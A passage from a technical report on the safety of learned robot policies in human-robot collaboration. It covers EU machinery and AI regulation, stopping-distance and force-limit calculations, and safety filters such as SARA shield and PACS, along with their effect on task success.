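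The Commission's guide to the Regulation could settle the question in practice, although it will not be binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the expert group approved four chapters on 5 November 2026, on subjects such as cybersecurity and seat belts. In October, the editorial group for the draft on AI-supported safety functions had not yet fully approved it. A company that wants to sell a person detector with a frozen model in January 2027 may therefore have to decide without official guidance, and the cautious choice is to involve a notified body.

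### The overlap with the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, was also due to apply to the same detector. That changed on 27 July 2026, when Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force. The regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moves machinery to a section of the AI Act's first annex. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to products in that section. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, the change came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

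The duties for high-risk AI will return through the Machinery Regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Regulation by delegated acts, and that these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and the reporting of serious incidents. Until machinery has its own AI standards, a product that complies with the relevant harmonised standards under the AI Act is presumed to meet the machinery requirements for high-risk AI.

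In March 2026, while the change was still under negotiation, TÜV AI.Lab warned of a regulatory vacuum lasting five to ten years. That now looks too pessimistic, because the final law requires the Commission to act by a set date. Even so, for about 18 months the Machinery Regulation will apply without the new AI requirements. EUROGIP notes that the general health and safety requirements remain in force during that time, and that the real effect of the reform depends on what the delegated acts contain. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, advises makers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones exist, and to consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

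The delegated acts will cover only AI that the AI Act classifies as high-risk. In machinery, AI is high-risk only if it is a safety component or is itself the product, and the product needs third-party assessment. If a frozen detector falls outside Part A because it is not "self-evolving", and no other rule requires third-party assessment, it may escape the high-risk requirements too.

The Omnibus also narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. AI used solely for purposes such as automation or performance no longer counts, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that an AI system does not fulfil a safety function merely because it is built into a regulated product. But AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts. Whether a VLA counts therefore depends on whether the safety layer makes its mistakes harmless. The maker of a slow arm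 that handles light plastic parts can plausibly say that it does, but this is much harder to say of an arm that picks up knives. If the safety layer did not make the knife-handling arm's mistakes harmless, its VLA would be a safety component under the AI Act but not under the Machinery Regulation, whose definition requires a component to be designed or intended for a safety function. The VLA would be high-risk only if the machine also needed third-party assessment.

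### Whether evidence about a network can support a SIL

An expert must assess the detector, but there is no generally accepted method for deciding whether the evidence supports SIL 1, SIL 2 or no SIL at all. This is true even if the maker provides careful records of the training data, a frozen model and excellent test results. *Sichere Maschinen* (2021), a German article on machine safety, describes a difficulty that arises before the expert's assessment. Makers must be able to assess the risks of their products, yet the designers of complex learning systems often cannot explain satisfactorily, even afterwards, why a system behaved as it did.

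Machine learning cannot reach a SIL by either of the established routes. The hardware route needs a failure rate, and a rate measured in one workplace may be wrong in another. Directly measuring a rate as low as cobots require would also take millions of hours of testing. The software route needs development methods that experts accept as sufficient for each SIL. TR 5469 lists many candidate methods but says that their effectiveness differs between applications, and it does not match them to SILs.

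Supporters can reply that IEC 61508 does not require a measured rate of dangerous failures for ordinary software either. Nobody has shown by experiment that code written with the methods for SIL 2 fails dangerously less than once in a million hours. Experts agreed on the methods, engineers used them for decades, and the results were good enough for the agreement to last. Committees could do the same for neural networks, starting with narrow tasks and low SILs. This seems a good answer to anyone who demands proof before any rules are written, but it does not justify a SIL 2 claim today, because neural networks do not yet have agreed methods or decades of use behind them.

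The other reply is to require less of the network. Suppose an application allows one dangerous failure in a million hours, and a conventional safety function by itself would fail ten times as often. The network then only has to catch nine out of ten of the cases that the conventional function misses. It is still part of the safety function, because the target cannot be met without it, but a developer can realistically test a claim of 90%. The tests would have to use the cases in which the conventional function fails, since a network that does well in general may do badly in those. This approach helps only where a conventional function can catch most of the dangerous cases. When a hand comes in above the scanner's plane, the network may be the only part of the system that can detect it.

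## Whether speed, distance and force limits hold when the path is not known in advance

The safety layer can enforce a speed limit on any path, but distance and force limits are harder to enforce when the path is not known in advance. The safe distance depends on how quickly the arm can stop, and the force of a blow depends on how much of the arm's mass is behind it. Both the stopping time and the mass behind the blow change as the arm moves.

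### The separation rule

Suppose a person is a distance *d*₀ from the arm and approaches at speed *v*ₕ while the arm moves towards them at speed *v*. The safety system needs a reaction time *T*ᵣ before the arm starts to brake, and the arm then slows down at a constant rate *a*. It travels *vT*ᵣ before braking and *v*²/(2*a*) during braking, which takes *v*/*a* seconds. The person keeps coming the whole time. With a margin *C* for measurement errors and for a hand that the sensor detects late, the arm stops just in time if

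*d*₀ − *C* = *v*ₕ(*T*ᵣ + *v*/*a*) + *vT*ᵣ + *v*²/(2*a*)

Solving this for *v* gives the highest speed at which the arm may move:

*v* = √(*v*ₕ² + (*aT*ᵣ)² + 2*a*(*d*₀ − *C*)) − *aT*ᵣ − *v*ₕ

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, applied this rule to a Universal Robots UR10e arm. They assumed a person approaching at 1.6 metres per second, a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking at 2.5 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.25 metres. The table compares the result with two less favourable cases. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* takes the higher approach speed, 2.0 metres per second, from ISO 13855, the standard on how fast people approach machines.

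| | Person at 1.6 m/s | Person at 2.0 m/s | Person at 1.6 m/s, arm brakes half as hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed allowed at 2 m | 1.41 m/s | 1.22 m/s | 0.85 m/s |
| Speed allowed at 1 m | 0.56 m/s | 0.43 m/s | 0.33 m/s |
| Distance at which the arm must stand still | 0.49 m | 0.55 m | 0.49 m |

The formula does not use the planned path. A sensor supplies *d*₀, the integrator chooses *v*ₕ and *C*, and the remaining terms describe how the arm stops. The rule therefore works for a learned policy as well as a taught program, provided that *T*ᵣ and *a* are right for whatever the arm is doing.

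That condition is demanding. Suppose the integrator enters a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared, but the arm manages only half of that in some posture. If the arm is moving at 1.41 metres per second towards a person 2 metres away, it and the person will together cover 3.05 metres before it stops, so the arm will hit the person while still moving.

### Stopping from any posture

Robot makers publish stopping data for only a limited set of cases. Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance at Emergency Stop* covers 33%, 66% and 100% of speed, payload and reach, with one axis moving at a time, in line with an annex to the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1. The manual section *Robot stopping distances according to ISO 10218-1* also gives single-axis figures and states that the arm can take longer to stop when several axes move. Learned policies usually move all the joints together, so the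 published figures may not include the worst case.

Stopping times differ greatly between joints. According to *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance*, part of the manual for a cobot with a 6-kilogram payload, the base joint stops in 210 milliseconds at full reach, speed and payload. The shoulder takes 500 milliseconds when the arm is moving downwards. In the extra 290 milliseconds, a person approaching at 1.6 metres per second covers 46 centimetres. An integrator whose program only swings the arm sideways could justify using the shorter time, but a learned policy may use either joint at any moment.

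Many installations use one fixed distance instead of recalculating it continuously. Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019), in *Safe physical HRI*, calculated this distance for a KUKA LBR iiwa, a cobot with seven joints. Its top speed was 1 metre per second, and it needed 0.1 seconds to react and 0.43 seconds to stop. In that time a person walks 0.85 metres and the arm moves 0.32 metres, so the distance is 1.17 metres. The standard requires such a value to cover the worst cases "over the entire course of the application". The arm's top speed came from measurements of its unconstrained movement, which is reasonable for a periodic task. With a learned policy, the application includes every motion the network might produce, and a few days of observation may not include the fastest one, so the calculation has to use a speed limit that the safety layer enforces.

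Some cobots can enforce limits on stopping as well. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020) ran a UR10e with safety settings of 300 milliseconds for stopping time and 0.3 metres for stopping distance in *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*. If the safety layer keeps the arm slow enough to meet both settings in every posture, the integrator does not need to know the path. A person moving at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.48 metres in 300 milliseconds. Adding the arm's 0.3 metres and a margin of 0.25 metres gives a fixed separation distance of 1.03 metres, plus an allowance for sensor delay. The payload setting must still be correct, because an arm carrying more than the set payload will take longer to stop.

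The rule also applies to every moving part of the arm. A taught program may keep the elbow on the far side of the bench, but a learned policy can swing it towards a person while the gripper hardly moves. A monitor that measures only the person's distance from the gripper would not detect this.

Separation monitoring does not need to know the path, but it is conservative because it assumes at every moment that the person is about to rush at the arm. In Parma and colleagues' simulation, the standard rule slowed the UR10e to 15% of its planned speed on average. Their alternative estimates the person's acceleration and predicts the smallest distance between the person and the arm while the arm brakes. The arm moved much faster with this method, but in a test on the real arm the predicted distance sometimes fell below the margin while the arm was still moving towards the person. They suggest using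 a larger margin to deal with this, which would reduce the speed gain.

### Energy, force and posture

Power and force limiting starts from the arm's kinetic energy, *E* = ½*mv*², where *m* is the effective mass, the mass that the arm presents at the point and in the direction of contact. Suppose a hand lies on a bench and gives way like a spring of stiffness *K*. A spring under a force *F* stores an energy of *F*²/(2*K*), and the arm comes to rest when the spring has absorbed all of *E*. The peak force is therefore

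*F* = √(2*KE*) = *v*√(*Km*)

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) calculates an effective mass of 4.26 kilograms for a Schunk arm in one test. The energy limit for a blunt contact with the hand is 0.49 joules, which allows this arm to move at up to 0.48 metres per second. With the hand stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre given in ISO/TS 15066, that energy corresponds to a peak force of about 270 newtons. At 0.25 metres per second, which many people in the field regard as safe, the arm has 0.13 joules of kinetic energy and the peak force is about 140 newtons.

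The path is missing from these formulas too, but the effective mass changes along it. For a contact in direction *u*,

1/*m* = *u*ᵀ *J* *M*⁻¹ *J*ᵀ *u*

where *M* describes how the arm's mass is distributed and *J* how movements of the joints translate into movement of the contact point. Both depend on the joint angles. A door is harder to push near the hinge than at the handle, and an arm similarly tends to present more mass when it is folded up close to its base.

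Svarny and colleagues measured the size of this effect in the force-map study. They drove the UR10e and a KUKA arm down onto a force-measuring device more than 400 times each, at different heights, distances from the base and speeds. Within one arm's workspace, the force at a given speed varied by more than 100%. For a UR10e descending at 0.2 metres per second, 14 centimetres above the level of its base, their fitted formula gives about 400 newtons at 52 centimetres from the base and about 185 newtons at 89 centimetres. A policy that puts a part down 37 centimetres closer to the base than usual can double the force on a hand underneath.

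The formula in ISO/TS 15066 leaves out posture and sets the robot's effective mass at half the mass of the arm's moving parts plus the payload. For the UR10e this is about 15 kilograms, which gives a predicted force of 212 newtons in both places. That is far too low near the base and somewhat too high further out. The specification allows 280 newtons on the hand in a brief impact and 140 if the hand stays trapped, so an integrator who relied on the formula could approve a descent that exceeds both limits.

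A force map works well when the path is unknown, because it describes the workspace rather than the program. Svarny and colleagues built theirs from 27 combinations of position and speed, and it underestimated the measured forces on the UR10e by at most 3.7%. They propose adding 10% to each prediction as a safety margin. But the map covers only an empty arm moving straight down, and a policy can also move the arm in from the side with an object in its gripper. If the Schunk arm picks up a two-kilogram casting, its effective mass rises to about 6.3 kilograms and the permitted speed for a blunt contact falls from 0.48 to 0.40 metres per second.

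### Sharp edges and trapped hands

The published contact limits come from tests with blunt objects. For tests with sharp objects, researchers have so far had to use animal tissue. In *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects* (2024), researchers dropped weights with different tips onto pig dew claws, which stood in for fingers held against a hard surface. In *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024), researchers used pendulums so that the specimen could swing away. Thumm and colleagues took their limits for sharp contact from these two studies. The speeds in the table follow from those limits for an effective mass of 4.26 kilograms.

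| Shape that hits the hand | Limit if the hand is trapped | Speed | Limit if the hand is free | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.49 J | 0.48 m/s | 0.49 J | 0.48 m/s |
| Wedge | 0.05 J | 0.15 m/s | 2.0 J | 0.97 m/s |
| Edge | 0.02 J | 0.10 m/s | 0.375 J | 0.42 m/s |
| Thin sheet | 0.11 J | 0.23 m/s | 0.9 J | 0.65 m/s |

According to Thumm and colleagues, the final draft of the 2025 standard contains a reduced-speed mode that treats any contact below 0.25 metres per second as safe. They reject this for heavy arms and sharp tools, and the energy figures support their objection. At 0.25 metres per second, the arm's energy is 0.13 joules, which is above all three limits for a sharp object and a trapped hand, and above the 0.11 joules that the standard allows for blunt contact with the face.

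Oddly, the table appears to allow a free hand to take four times as much energy from a wedge as from a blunt object. The blunt limits are based on pain, while the sharp ones are based on visible damage to pig skin, and a blow can hurt a good deal without breaking the skin. A cautious integrator would use the lower figure.

The limits for sharp objects are also less certain than they look. In *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026) added 1,080 glancing impacts on pig feet. A glancing edge caused no cuts or abrasions below 0.78 joules, about twice the table's limit for a free hand, so designing for a head-on blow seems cautious. However, some cuts occurred even at the lowest mass and speed tested with the edge, so the true threshold may be lower. The thresholds are fifth percentiles, so they do not fully rule out injury, and Kirschner and colleagues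 expect human skin to tolerate no more than pig skin does.

A trapped hand is much more vulnerable because it cannot move away. When the arm hits a free hand, part of its energy pushes the hand along, and only ½*μv*² goes into deforming it, where 1/*μ* = 1/*m*(robot) + 1/*m*(hand). With the standard's figure of 0.6 kilograms for a hand, *μ* is 0.53 kilograms for the Schunk arm. If the hand is trapped against a bench, the arm's full 4.26 kilograms replaces *μ*, so eight times as much energy goes into deforming the hand at the same speed.

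*Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* points out that clamping can occur only in certain areas of a workspace, and that good design or organisation can keep people out of them. With a fixed path, an integrator could find the few places where the gripper came close to something solid, such as the fixture in the housing task, and raise the path or slow the arm there. A learned policy, however, can lower the gripper anywhere on the bench, press a part against the wall of the tray, or fold the arm so that two of its links close on a wrist.

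Without a known path, the integrator can assume that clamping is possible everywhere. This slows the arm fairly little if the gripper is blunt, but an edge limits it to 0.10 metres per second over the whole workspace, so it takes ten seconds to cross a one-metre bench. The alternative is to calculate, many times a second, whether the next movement could trap somebody.

### SARA shield

Thumm and colleagues built a system that does this. SARA shield (the name stands for Safe Autonomous human-robot collaboration through Reachability Analysis) sits between the source of the actions, which may be a learned policy, and the motors. It follows the Simplex pattern, with braking as the fallback, but it permits contact as long as the contact is gentle enough. On the real arm it ran about 167 times a second. Each cycle has these steps:

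1. The shield converts the policy's latest action into a goal and plans an *intended trajectory* towards it, which lasts for a single time step.
2. It appends a *fail-safe trajectory*, a braking motion along the same path that ends in a complete stop. The two together form the monitored trajectory.
3. It computes reachable sets for short intervals until the stop. For the arm, these contain every point that a link could occupy, including tracking errors. For the person, they start from the measured position of each body part and grow at 1.6 metres per second in all directions.
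4. It checks whether the sets of any link and any body part overlap. If they do not, contact is impossible.
5. If they overlap, it classifies the possible contact as free or clamping. Clamping requires the body part to be within reach of both the link and something solid, or of two links.
6. It compares the link's kinetic energy with the limit for that body part, that kind of contact and the shape of that link or tool.
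7. If every interval passes, the arm executes the intended step. If a single interval fails, the arm follows the fail-safe trajectory from the last cycle that passed.

During a 0.3-second stop, a fingertip's reachable set grows to a ball with a radius of 48 centimetres. Sets of that size touch a bench or another link nearly all the time, so step 5 would report clamping far too often without further tests. The shield therefore rules out clamping if the gap between the link and the solid object is wider than the body part, or if every point of the link is moving away from the relevant surfaces. It checks every point rather than only the nearest because one end of a link can swing towards a wall while the other end moves away. Two hands on top of each other need a wider gap than one, so the shield treats body parts that could touch as a single larger part.

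Safety over time follows by induction, as in the Simplex proof. The arm starts at rest, and after every cycle it has a braking motion that the shield has checked to a standstill. The check requires only the policy's next action. No one has come closer to a direct answer on whether the limits hold when the path is unknown.

The guarantee covers the initial impact, which Thumm and colleagues take to be the first half second, but not the steady pressure on a hand that stays trapped after the arm stops. They handled that pressure separately, with a reaction that used a force sensor at the tip of the arm and responded within 100 milliseconds.

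### How the shield performed

To measure how much protection slows the arm, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks for three minutes each, such as stacking blocks, driving screws and assembling robot modules. They replayed the 30 recordings in simulation next to an arm that moved back and forth between two positions on a tabletop. The table shows the distance the arm covered along its trajectory, as a share of the distance it covered without protection.

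| Method | Blunt tool | Sharp tool | Provably safe under the study's assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop whenever anybody is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% | 6.8% | Yes |
| Constant limit of 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | 38.5% | No |
| Dynamic separation monitoring, with the latest possible stop | 59.2% | 59.2% | Yes |
| Speed limit from effective mass, person assumed to stand still | 83.4% | 80.4% | No |
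| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% | 82.3% | Yes |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | 92.5% | Yes |

The people in the recordings had worked beside a stationary arm, so they did not dodge it or wait for it. But a trial with the real arm moving gave similar figures, 93.7% for SARA shield and 55.9% for dynamic separation monitoring. For a sharp tool, classifying the contacts gains about ten percentage points over treating them all as clamping. The gain is the same for a blunt tool, which is harder to explain because the blunt limits are the same for free and clamped hands.

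None of these trials used a learned policy. The arm followed a typical pick-and-place motion between two fixed positions, so the percentages may not apply to a robot that pauses, retries and reaches into unusual places. The proof still holds for a learned policy because it does not depend on where the actions come from, but it does not cover how well the policy does its task under such interventions.

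Two further experiments tested whether the arm stayed within its energy limits. In the clamping test, the arm pressed on a certified force-measuring device that imitated the stiffness of five body parts, with four tool shapes and five repetitions of each combination. None of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit. Thumm and colleagues entered the position of the simulated body part by hand, so the test covered the arm and the calculation but not the detection of a person. For the sharp shapes, they used the spring formula to convert the energy limits into forces, so the results show that the arm kept to the limits but not that the limits prevent cuts.

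In the test of free contact, the arm hit a pendulum weighing between 1.1 and 6.1 kilograms, and a tracking system measured how high the pendulum swung. With limits from 0.1 to 0.7 joules, the pendulum never received more energy than the shield allowed. This is weaker evidence about the arm's own energy, because the pendulum takes up only part of it if the collision is not perfectly elastic. At higher speeds the pendulum received much less than the limit, and Thumm and colleagues suspect that the collisions were not elastic. The test is still relevant to injury, which depends on the energy that reaches the body.

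### Assumptions that may fail in a factory

SARA shield's proof assumes, among other things, that the arm follows its commanded trajectory within a known error. That is reasonable for industrial hardware and easy to test, but the proof's other assumptions need more care.

The proof assumes that the system knows where every body part is, within a fixed error and delay. In the experiments, a motion-tracking system measured these positions using markers. Factory workers will not put on markers for every shift, so *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* replaces them with cameras and neural networks, whose reliability has to be established separately. If the system loses track of a worker's hand, the reachable sets start from the wrong place and the proof no longer applies.

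One assumption is that no body part approaches faster than 1.6 metres per second. This is reasonable for walking, but a person who grabs a falling part can move a hand faster. The camera study assumes 2.0 metres per second and excluded faster recorded motions from its tests, so its results do not cover such a grab either. Choosing a higher speed would fix the problem, but it would make the sets larger and cause more braking.

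**The energy check assumes that the person does not strike the robot.** It counts only the arm's own speed. If the arm moves at 0.48 metres per second and a worker reaches towards it at 1.6, their combined speed is 2.08 metres per second, and the energy that deforms the hand is nearly 19 times what the check calculates for a hand at rest. Most force-limiting methods share this assumption, and it has a sensible basis, since a person can also hurt a hand on a stationary machine. But workers often reach for a part without looking, and a learned policy makes such collisions more likely because workers cannot learn where the arm will be.

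The shield assumes that the system has a model of every solid object that could trap somebody. The integrator can supply one for a bolted-down bench and fixture, but it becomes inaccurate when somebody leaves a steel crate on the bench. The shield then treats a hand in front of the crate as free to move away and lets an edge approach at 0.42 metres per second instead of 0.10, with 19 times the energy that a trapped hand can take. This assumption seems the least realistic for a robot that takes spoken instructions, because the robot moves solid objects around all day.

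The shield also needs the shape and weight of what the gripper holds as inputs. If the robot uses one tool and handles one kind of part, the integrator can enter the worst-case shape in advance. If the robot may pick up anything on the bench, the integrator has to either always assume a sharp edge or rely on a network to recognise the object, which would make that network part of the safety function.

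An integrator can avoid modeling the surroundings by treating every contact as clamping. In the simulation, the arm still made 82.3% of the progress it made without protection, far more than it made with separation monitoring. For a learned policy on a cluttered bench, this looks like the better choice.

### What would settle the question

Most of the missing evidence for separation monitoring could come from measurement. A maker would have to stop the arm from many postures, with several joints moving and different payloads, and search for the slowest stop. The result would be a bound on stopping time and distance that holds for any command, or a certified function that keeps both below set values in every posture. An integrator could then apply the separation rule to any policy without examining its paths.

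Force limiting needs a similar search for the largest contact forces. The tests should choose the postures, directions and payloads that produce the largest forces within the configured limits, because a week of measuring the policy's contacts may miss a worst posture that it adopts only once a year. If the forces stay below the limits for a trapped hand everywhere, the path does not matter. A light arm with a rounded gripper can probably meet this condition at a useful speed today. Sharp tools would also require better injury data, ideally from tests on human tissue at energies below those that cut the pig specimens.

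A faster arm with a sharp tool would need something like SARA shield running on safety-rated hardware. The decisive test would connect that shield to a vision-language-action model (VLA) at an ordinary workbench, let people rearrange the bench without telling the system, and use instrumented dummy hands in place of real ones. A single contact above the limit for a trapped hand would show which assumption had failed.

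## Whether a learned policy still works when a safety filter intervenes

SARA shield's proof covers what the arm can do to a person, but a safe arm may still fail to finish its task. A learned policy is reliable only in situations similar to its demonstrations. If a filter pushes the gripper ten centimetres sideways to avoid a hand, the wrist camera may show the tray from an angle that no demonstration contained, making the policy's next actions unreliable. Those actions may move the gripper back towards the hand and trigger the filter again, and this can repeat until the robot drops the part or runs out of time. A taught program copes better because the controller can always steer the arm back to the next stored position.

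### How a barrier function changes an action

Many filters for learned policies use a control barrier function. The engineer chooses a function *h* of the robot's state *x* that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The robot must keep *h*(*x*) ≥ 0, and the filter ensures this with a condition on how fast *h* changes:

ḣ + α(*h*) ≥ 0

Here ḣ is the rate of change of *h*, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition lets *h* fall quickly far from the boundary, where α(*h*) is large, but not at all at the boundary, where α(*h*) is zero. A robot that starts in the safe set and always meets this condition never leaves the set.

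In each cycle, the filter looks for the action *u* that meets the condition and differs least from the policy's action. This is a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that a computer can solve in about a millisecond:

minimise ½‖*u* − *u*(policy)‖² subject to ∇*h*(*x*)ᵀ[*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*] + α(*h*(*x*)) ≥ 0

The term *f* describes how the state changes by itself, and *g* describes how it responds to a command, so the first part of the constraint is ḣ. If the policy's action meets the constraint, the filter passes it on unchanged.

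Suppose a gripper moves straight towards a motionless hand at distance *d*, and the engineer wants a margin of 10 centimetres. Then *h* = *d* − 0.10, and moving at speed *v* makes ḣ = −*v*. With α(*h*) = 2*h*, the condition ḣ ≥ −α(*h*) becomes *v* ≤ 2*h*. The policy commands 0.25 metres per second throughout. At 40 centimetres the limit is 0.60 metres per second, so the filter leaves the command unchanged. At 20 centimetres the filter cuts the speed to 0.20, and at 12 centimetres to 0.04.

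If the hand approaches at 0.30 metres per second, the condition becomes *v* ≤ 2*h* − 0.30. At 20 centimetres the limit is −0.10, so the gripper has to back away. In three dimensions, the filter corrects only the motion towards or away from the hand, so the arm may also slide sideways round it. In both cases the arm leaves the path set by the policy.

A filter that brakes along the intended path would instead stop the gripper on that path. The person's hand could then touch the robot arm, which separation monitoring permits when the arm is stationary, and the camera images would still resemble the demonstrations.

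### PACS and the cost of braking

*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) presents a braking filter called PACS (path-consistent safety filtering). PACS turns the policy's action chunk into a smooth trajectory. It then checks up to 1,000 times a second whether the arm may continue, using reachable sets and fail-safe trajectories as SARA shield does. In the experiments on a real arm, the policy received images and joint angles but no velocities, so its inputs were much the same whether the arm had stopped at a point or was moving through it.

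The simulated test used a diffusion policy and three standard tasks: lifting a cube, putting a can in a bin and fitting a square nut onto a peg. A ball moved across the table during each of the 100 runs per task.

| Controller | Lift | Can | Square | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, direct control of the gripper's position | 100% | 99% | 74% | 91% |
| No filter, PACS's joint-space control | 92% | 83% | 34% | 70% |
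| Barrier function | 11% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| PACS, no contact allowed | 97% | 80% | 30% | 69% |
| PACS, gentle contact allowed | 93% | 85% | 38% | 72% |

The effect of PACS on task success depends on which unfiltered controller is used for comparison. Compared with the same joint-space control with the filter switched off, braking did not measurably reduce success. But adding PACS to the 91% controller would lower success by about 20 percentage points, mostly on the square nut. Römer and colleagues attribute this loss to small errors in converting gripper positions into joint angles. The two unfiltered controllers also differed in how many actions they executed before calling the policy again (eight versus two), which may have contributed. The experiment therefore supports the claim about braking, but it doesn't show that PACS can be added to any existing policy without reducing success.

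The barrier function's 4% success rate is also not representative of barrier functions in general. On a real Franka arm sorting blocks next to a person, the same kind of filter succeeded in 43% of runs, compared with 80% for PACS. The recorded paths showed the barrier function pushing the arm into positions from which the policy struggled to recover.

The filter was tested on three real-world tasks: putting red blocks in a box while a person took the green ones, picking blocks from a moving hand, and putting a fork with food into a mouth. Each combination of task and policy had 30 runs with the filter off and 30 with it on. Success rates without and with the filter were 77% and 80% for sorting, and 63% and 63% for feeding. For the handover, they were 100% and 97% with a diffusion policy, and 77% and 80% with SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model. Over all 120 runs per setting, success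 averaged 79% without the filter and 80% with it, although samples of this size could hide a true loss of nearly ten percentage points.

The measured feeding runs used a printed face with a cut-out mouth instead of a person. The energy limit was 0.001 joules because a fork could hit an eye. An arm with an effective mass of 4 kilograms reaches that energy at about 2 centimetres per second. Römer and colleagues also tried the task with a person but did not measure a success rate.

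Without the filter, the policies broke the safety constraints 56% of the time and at some point in every run. A violation means that the arm could have reached the person with too much energy, not that it did. With the PACS filter there were no violations, but it brakes according to the same criterion, so this mainly confirms that it worked as designed.

Pausing can disrupt a learned policy, especially on a robot with two arms. In *Learn the Task, Not the Schedule*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2026) paused one arm for 4 seconds while the other did an unrelated job. The other arm finished 2.56 seconds late because the policy had learned to time each arm by the other. In a letter-sorting task, three policies succeeded in 90% to 92% of runs from the usual starting state, but in only 0% to 36% when one arm was unusually far ahead or behind. Retiming the recorded demonstrations cut the delay in the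 pause test to 0.25 seconds. A safety filter for a two-armed robot should probably stop both arms together.

Even a single arm may stay still longer than the safety filter requires if it stops just before a difficult movement. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) reports that policies copy the short pauses people make before such movements.

### Policies that can recover from a detour

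Braking alone does not let a robot continue its task when a stationary obstacle is in the way. PACS would wait in front of a crate indefinitely, and Römer and colleagues leave such obstacles to future work. In *Interactive Diffusion Policy*, Son, Kang and colleagues (2026) show a stop-only robot waiting near an obstacle until the run timed out. Their alternative uses proximity sensors on the arm to move it away from obstacles. Without further help, the policy then made new mistakes. The arm struck the work surface in one run and dropped the object in another.

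In a separate test of recovery, the robot started from eight displaced positions, with ten trials each. The policy alone finished the task in 25% of trials. Guidance from a model trained on the policy's ordinary runs raised this to 63.8%. Training that model on real avoidance movements, with a person helping the robot back when it got stuck, raised it to 91.3%.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, change the policy's training data instead. Their method, InteR-VLA, uses a barrier function as the filter and trains the policy on demonstrations that reach the same goal in different ways. One set has curved and offset paths with no obstacle. In the other, people steer the robot over an obstacle or around its left or right side. Each version used 200 demonstrations per task. In the test, an obstacle always blocked the direct path.

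| Model and task | No filter, ordinary data | Filter, ordinary data | Filter, varied paths | Filter, avoidance paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge into basket | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| π0.5, closing a drawer | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge into basket | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, closing a drawer | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The table shows how often the robot finished the task. Every unfiltered run involved a collision and no filtered run did, so the unfiltered policies had a *safe* success rate of 0%, which is the baseline for the headline result of "up to 90% from 0%". The filter with ordinary data already reached 5% to 40%, so the effect of the varied data alone is smaller, though still large. The effect also held with two obstacles at once or an unfamiliar gooseneck-shaped one, where π0.5 finished at least 55% of runs after training on varied data, compared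 with 5% or less after ordinary training.

With 20 runs per cell, 90% means 18 successes, and the true rate could be as low as 70%. The obstacles were also stationary, so the result may not carry over to a worker who moves in response to the robot. The filter was still needed even with the varied data. When Huang and colleagues removed it from π0.5 in the sponge task, only 65% to 80% of runs avoided a collision with familiar obstacles, and only 35% to 50% did with unfamiliar ones.

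The same mathematics can also keep the policy in situations similar to its training demonstrations. Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, define *h* as positive where the goal is visible and the camera view resembles the demonstrations. A correction keeps the arm in that region. In tests with a real arm in uncluttered scenes, it raised one diffusion policy's success rate from about 60% to 86%. This protects only performance, and combining it with a barrier function for people could create conflicts, since a person may be standing in the region where the policy works best.

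### Filters for VLAs in clutter

A filter can also improve task success by preventing collisions that spoil the task. For example, an arm that knocks over a carton may hide the object it is supposed to pick up. *VLSA* tested this on SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark with everyday objects as obstacles. Its filter, AEGIS, raised π0.5's share of collision-free runs from 17.1% to 68.9% and its success rate from 57.8% to 67.5%. But some runs failed after the arm had avoided the obstacle, for example because the filter had lifted the arm to heights rare in the training data. *VLSA* calls this safety-induced distribution shift and recommends training data that cover such states.

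VLPSA, which protects the whole arm and the object it holds, also had mixed results. Wilkinson and colleagues found that success rose from 49.1% to 55.5% overall but fell from 49.5% to 39.0% in the suite that varies the target object. Some failures occurred when the policy kept reaching for an object that the filter blocked the arm from touching. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) suggests what a filter could achieve with better information. Its filter predicted the outcome of actions with an exact simulator, which a real workbench does not have. The filter raised safety by 11.5 to 30.8 points in eight combinations of policy and benchmark, and reduced success by about 5 points at most.

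Moving obstacles are harder to handle because asking a vision-language model what is in the scene takes too long to repeat at every step. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Model Already Knows* that one of π0.5's attention heads, which weight different parts of the image, usually points to the object the policy is reaching for. Their filter exempts that object and treats everything else as an obstacle. With moving obstacles, their filter had collisions in 27% of runs on average, compared with 71% for a filter that located one obstacle at the start and never updated its position. The success rate was 69%, the same as without a filter. The weakness is that the filter relies on the policy it is supposed to check. If the policy mistakes a worker's hand for its target, the filter may exempt the hand.

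### What the proofs assume

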